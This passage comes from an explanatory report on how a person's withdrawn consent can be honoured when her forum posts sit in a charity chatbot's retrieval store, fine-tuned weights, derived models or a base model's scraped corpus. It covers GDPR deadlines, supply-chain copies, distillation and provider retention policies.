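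Neither citations nor commitments can reveal a copy that the charity has kept on a disconnected laptop. Wang and colleagues concede a similar limit in training, where their system can't stop a trainer who holds the data from secretly passing it on. Inspections, contracts and the threat of fines may discourage secret copying, but there is no proof that a secret copy doesn't exist.

### Why the auditor needs the training record

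Even a perfect audit of the store would miss any earlier use of her posts in training, including by the developer of the model the charity started with. Testing the chatbot with the store switched off can fail to detect training on a single post, so the auditor also needs the training record.

Proofs of training depend on this record too. A zero-knowledge proof can show that the weights came from the dataset with a certain fingerprint, but nobody can tell from the fingerprint whether that dataset contains her words. Somebody has to search the dataset for her posts, the examples made from them and the quotations in other members' replies. The charity also must have committed to the record before she withdrew, or it could write a new one afterwards that leaves out her words.

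The charity can keep such a record without keeping most of the data that she wants deleted. It can store a hash of each training example, with the identifiers of the posts it came from, and delete the text. Ordinary hashes, like a Bloom filter, would let anyone with a copy of her post check whether it was in the training set. Mixing a secret key into each hash prevents that if the charity gives the key only to the auditor. But the hashes match only exact copies, so the auditor has to search for paraphrases and partial quotations before the charity deletes the text.

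## How fast, how precisely and across how many copies consent can be withdrawn

An auditor can check only the copies that somebody knows about, and the charity can delete only those too. It also has a deadline. Article 12(3) of the GDPR gives a controller one month to tell the member what it has done about her request, or up to three months if the request is complex. Some routes meet that deadline much more easily than others:

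| Route | Who can act | How long it takes | Smallest unit | Undoing it | Copies already passed on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting from a store | Whoever runs the store | Seconds to bar a passage; weeks or months until logs and backups expire | One passage | Easy while the passage is only barred; afterwards somebody has to supply it again | Exported copies keep the passage |
| Retraining | Whoever has the training data and the computing power | Hours for a short fine-tuning run; months for a large model | One record, if the developer can find all its copies | Requires training again | Old weights keep its influence |
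| Dropping a module | Whoever holds the model | Minutes | Everything the module learned from | Easy if somebody kept the module | Old copies keep the module |
| Approximate unlearning | Whoever holds the weights and, usually, the forget set | An hour or so in small tests | One record in principle, with some damage to similar ones | Can happen by accident | Old weights keep its influence |
| Output filter | Whoever runs the chatbot | Minutes | A phrase, name or topic, often including other people's | Easy | Copies run without the filter |

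A retrieval store gives the member the most direct control. The charity could put a delete button beside every post, so she could exclude her own passages without asking anyone. If her posts are in the model's weights, she has to ask the developer and wait.

Deletion from a store is less precise when a model has written notes based on many members' posts, because destroying one member's key can also destroy other members' material.

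Being able to undo a removal helps if the member changes her mind, but a removal can also be undone by accident. Restoring a backup can do this, and *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) confirms that further fine-tuning on harmless text can too.

### Models in the dark

Graßhoff and colleagues use the term "models in the dark" for derived models that people further up the supply chain cannot properly trace. If a model contains personal data, every model derived from it may hold another copy of that data, usually at another organisation. Organisations rarely know about anyone in the chain beyond those they deal with directly.

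Suppose the charity's partner fine-tunes the chatbot for teenagers and gives the result to a hospital, which compresses it for a clinic. Of the other three organisations, the charity knows only the partner, and the clinic knows only the hospital. If the clinic's chatbot reveals the member's diagnosis and she complains, the clinic can fix its own copy, but the other three will still have theirs. If she complains to the charity instead, it can't tell her that the clinic exists.

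A controller's duties regarding other copies depend on how it distributed the model. A company that only offers its model as a service has one place to update. A developer that gave the weights to particular organisations has to notify them under Article 19. Graßhoff and colleagues read the CNIL's guidance as also requiring the developer to send them the new version and, if necessary, bind them by contract to use it. A developer that published the weights has to take reasonable steps to inform other controllers under Article 17(2), taking account of the available technology and the cost. People have downloaded Meta's Llama models more than a billion times, so reaching everyone who downloaded them is practically impossible.

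Graßhoff and colleagues suggest building an update mechanism into published models, as software companies do. That would help with people who want to comply, but others could keep the old file.

Updating the original model also doesn't change models already derived from it. The partner made its model by fine-tuning the charity's. To remove the posts, the partner would have to repeat its fine-tuning from the charity's new version, the hospital would have to compress the result again, and the clinic would have to install it.

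Real model families are much larger than this one. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) mapped 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them. One of IBM's Granite models had 146 documented derivatives over five generations, and only 18 of them came directly from IBM's version. Developers' published descriptions of their models also tended to get shorter from one generation to the next.

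Many models have no documented parent. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) counted 1.92 million models on the same site and found that 29.6% named a base model and 7.1% named their training datasets. Some of the other 70% are original models with no parent to name. In a survey reported in *When Model Release Meets Model Reuse* (2026), only 27.9% of model producers and 31.4% of model users had been able to trace the lineage of models they wanted to reuse.

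Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues (2026), in *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference*, tried to work out which language models were derived from which without relying on what developers report. Fine-tuning makes a model better at predicting the texts it trained on, and models later derived from it inherit some of that improvement. The researchers used this inherited improvement to identify the right parent 74% of the time when they tested the models on the actual training examples. Guessing would succeed about 17% of the time in their seven-model families.

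That is a good result for a method that doesn't inspect the weights, and it also shows that training data leaves traces in later generations. But the method needs a complete list of the models in the family and the tasks developers trained them on, and undocumented models are missing from such a list.

### Merged and distilled copies

The method also excludes merged models, which have more than one parent. The simplest kind of merge averages the weights:

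θ(merged) = ½ θ(charity) + ½ θ(other)

If both parent models started from the same base model, the merged model keeps half of the shift that the charity's fine-tuning caused. Only a test of the merged model could show whether that is enough for it to recite one of the twelve posts. Anyone who kept both parents can quickly merge again using the charity's retrained model, but someone who kept only the merged model can't separate the two.

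Distillation passes on less of the memorised text. In *Memorization Dynamics in Knowledge Distillation for Language Models*, Borkar, Chadha and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a "teacher" model with 12 billion weights on a million web texts, then trained a "student" with 1.4 billion weights to match its predictions on the same texts. The student memorised 0.07% of them, compared with 0.17% for a model of the same size fine-tuned in the ordinary way. Of the 1,955 texts that the teacher had memorised and the ordinary small model had not, the student memorised only 18, or 0.9%.

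Student models inherited 2.7 times as many of the texts that only the teacher model had memorised when they learned from text it wrote instead of from its probabilities. Training on written text is the more worrying case for withdrawal, because anyone who can query a chatbot can train a model on its answers. The experiment doesn't fully cover this case, though, because the students were also trained on the original texts. A model trained only on the charity's chatbot's answers would probably inherit less, unless many of those answers quoted the person who withdrew consent.

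*Sleeping Secrets* warns that even if a model passes a test for memorised posts, versions fine-tuned from it may reveal posts the test missed.

### Hosted stores and copied ones

If the partner's chatbot searches the charity's store over the internet, one deletion removes a passage from both organisations' later searches. If the partner downloaded the store, the charity has to ask the partner to delete the passage from its copy. This is still easier than removing the passage from a model's weights, because the partner can find it by its number.

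Synchronisation, in which software regularly copies changes from one store to another, helps only if it copies deletions too and the other store stays connected. A store that stops synchronising may keep an old copy. A synchronised deletion also does not remove material that a chatbot has already used. When a ChatGPT user disconnects an app such as an e-mail account, OpenAI stops future access to it, but the app's data remains in conversations that used it until the user deletes those conversations.

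The language model's supplier may also hold copies, because it receives the retrieved passages in the prompt. According to Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?*, the company normally deletes business customers' API data within 30 days, though it may keep some longer to enforce its rules or comply with the law. Since June 2026, Anthropic has required 30 days' retention for its most capable "Mythos-class" models on every platform that offers them. A passage that the charity's software retrieved an hour before consent was withdrawn could therefore stay on another company's servers for another month.

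### What the large providers offer

Much like the charity's chatbot, consumer chatbots keep chats, files and memories in stores, and some chats also go into training. OpenAI removes a deleted chat from the user's account immediately. According to OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, the company permanently deletes the chat within 30 days, unless it has already separated the chat from the account and removed identifying details, or has to keep it for security or legal reasons. A file the user saved separately stays until she deletes it too, and a file uploaded to a custom version of ChatGPT stays until somebody deletes that version.

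According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, users who want to remove a saved memory need to separately delete the memory, the chat it came from and any other source that contains the information. OpenAI may keep logs of the deleted memory for up to 30 more days. Users can also choose "Don't mention this again", a form of output suppression that makes ChatGPT less likely to bring the subject up but deletes nothing.

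A court can override a company's promise to delete data. In 2025, a court order in The New York Times's copyright case required OpenAI to keep data it would normally have deleted. OpenAI complied while challenging the order.

Google lets users delete their Gemini chats at any time, but not the copies that human reviewers have looked at. Under its *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026), Google can keep those copies for up to three years, disconnected from the user's account. In Europe, Google relies on consent for Gemini's memory feature and for using voice recordings to improve its services, but on legitimate interests for improving its models with ordinary chats. Users can therefore withdraw consent for the first two uses but can only object to the third.

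According to Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, if a user turns off the training setting, the company stops using her old and new chats for future training. But the chats stay in training runs already in progress and in finished models. OpenAI's opt-out covers only new conversations, according to its *How your data is used to improve model performance*.

Developers of open models make similar promises about later versions. The opt-out procedure in *EngGPT2* (2026) covers only "future model iterations". *Apertus 1.5* (2026) goes somewhat further by applying opt-outs retroactively. If a site's owner blocks AI crawlers this year, the next model's training data also excludes copies of the site's pages from earlier years.

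### If the twelve posts were only in the store

The charity bars the member's passages from retrieval within seconds of her request. Over the next day or two, it deletes the passages, rebuilds the index, empties the cache and deletes or rewrites any notes that a model made from her posts.

The model provider deletes the copies in its logs within about 30 days if the standard terms apply. If the charity keeps backups for 90 days, those will be the last copies deleted, unless it encrypted her passages with a key used only for them and can destroy that key. Within the one-month limit, the charity can tell her that the chatbot no longer uses her posts and give her the date when the backups will be deleted.

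Any quotations in other members' posts remain, as does anything newcomers saved from the chatbot's answers. The charity can search the forum for quotations, but it cannot get back an answer that somebody copied into an e-mail.

### If the charity fine-tuned on them

The charity does everything it would do for the store and turns on a temporary filter the same day. It then finds the training examples made from her posts, removes them along with any quotations, and repeats the fine-tuning from the ready-made model. The fine-tuning may take only hours. Finding the examples and testing the new chatbot will probably take longer, but a month should be enough if the charity kept a record of which examples came from which posts.

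The charity then replaces the chatbot and deletes the old weights, including saved checkpoints and backups. The partner has to do the same with its copy, and the charity is in a much stronger position if their contract already requires this. If the partner has fine-tuned its copy, it needs to redo the fine-tuning on the new model and pass the request on to the hospital.

The charity can completely remove her posts from its own model, except for any paraphrases it failed to find. It can't promise her anything about the clinic. If the partner has published its version, her posts may remain in copies that nobody can recall, and the charity should tell her so.

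### If they were in a base model's scraped corpus

Suppose the forum was public until a few years ago, and a crawler copied her posts before the charity closed it. She never gave consent to the company that trained the base model, so she has to object or ask for erasure on a ground other than withdrawn consent, and the charity can't remove her posts from that model for her.

Her posts may have reached the company through Common Crawl, a non-profit that publishes huge archives of web pages. The New York Times said in its lawsuit against OpenAI that Common Crawl made up 60% of GPT-3's training mix, according to Press Gazette. Common Crawl's director, Skrenta, explains in *Setting the Record Straight* (2025) that it cannot edit an archive after publishing it without breaking the files' integrity. When somebody asks for removal, Common Crawl leaves the pages out of later crawls and hides them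 from its public search tools. The pages remain in the old archive and in the copies that developers have downloaded.

Removing material from Common Crawl can be slow. A group representing Danish publishers asked for removal in July 2024, and PPC Land reports that in December Common Crawl's lawyer said the work was about 50% complete. Press Gazette, citing The Atlantic, reports that the group's material was still available in November 2025.

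She can also write to the company that trained the model. Anthropic, for example, asks for details such as the prompt, a screenshot of the answer and the relevant web addresses. It considers each request individually and may decline if it has a lawful reason. It warns that it has limited ability to find one person's information in its training data. A request is therefore easiest to make after the model has already revealed something.

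If the base model is Apertus, its developers would leave her old pages out of the next version's training data once the charity blocks AI crawlers from those addresses. Copies of her posts on other websites would stay in the data. The developers' use policy, quoted in a forum discussion titled *Apertus*, makes each person who has already downloaded the weights responsible for the personal data they process. It advises them to download a filter every six months that reflects the deletion requests the developers have received. The filter is a file of hashes, so it would presumably miss a reworded sentence, and a new request could take half a year to reach even a user who follows this advice. Swiss AI's model card, *Apertus 70B 2509*, lists no filter yet.

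The charity can block answers about her within minutes, or switch to a base model whose developer can show that it didn't train on the forum. Switching means repeating any fine-tuning, so it might take a few weeks. Either step protects her only from the charity's own chatbot. With other companies' chatbots, she has to wait for each company's next model, which may be a year away and may still be trained on her posts. The current weights, and every model derived from them, can stay in use indefinitely.
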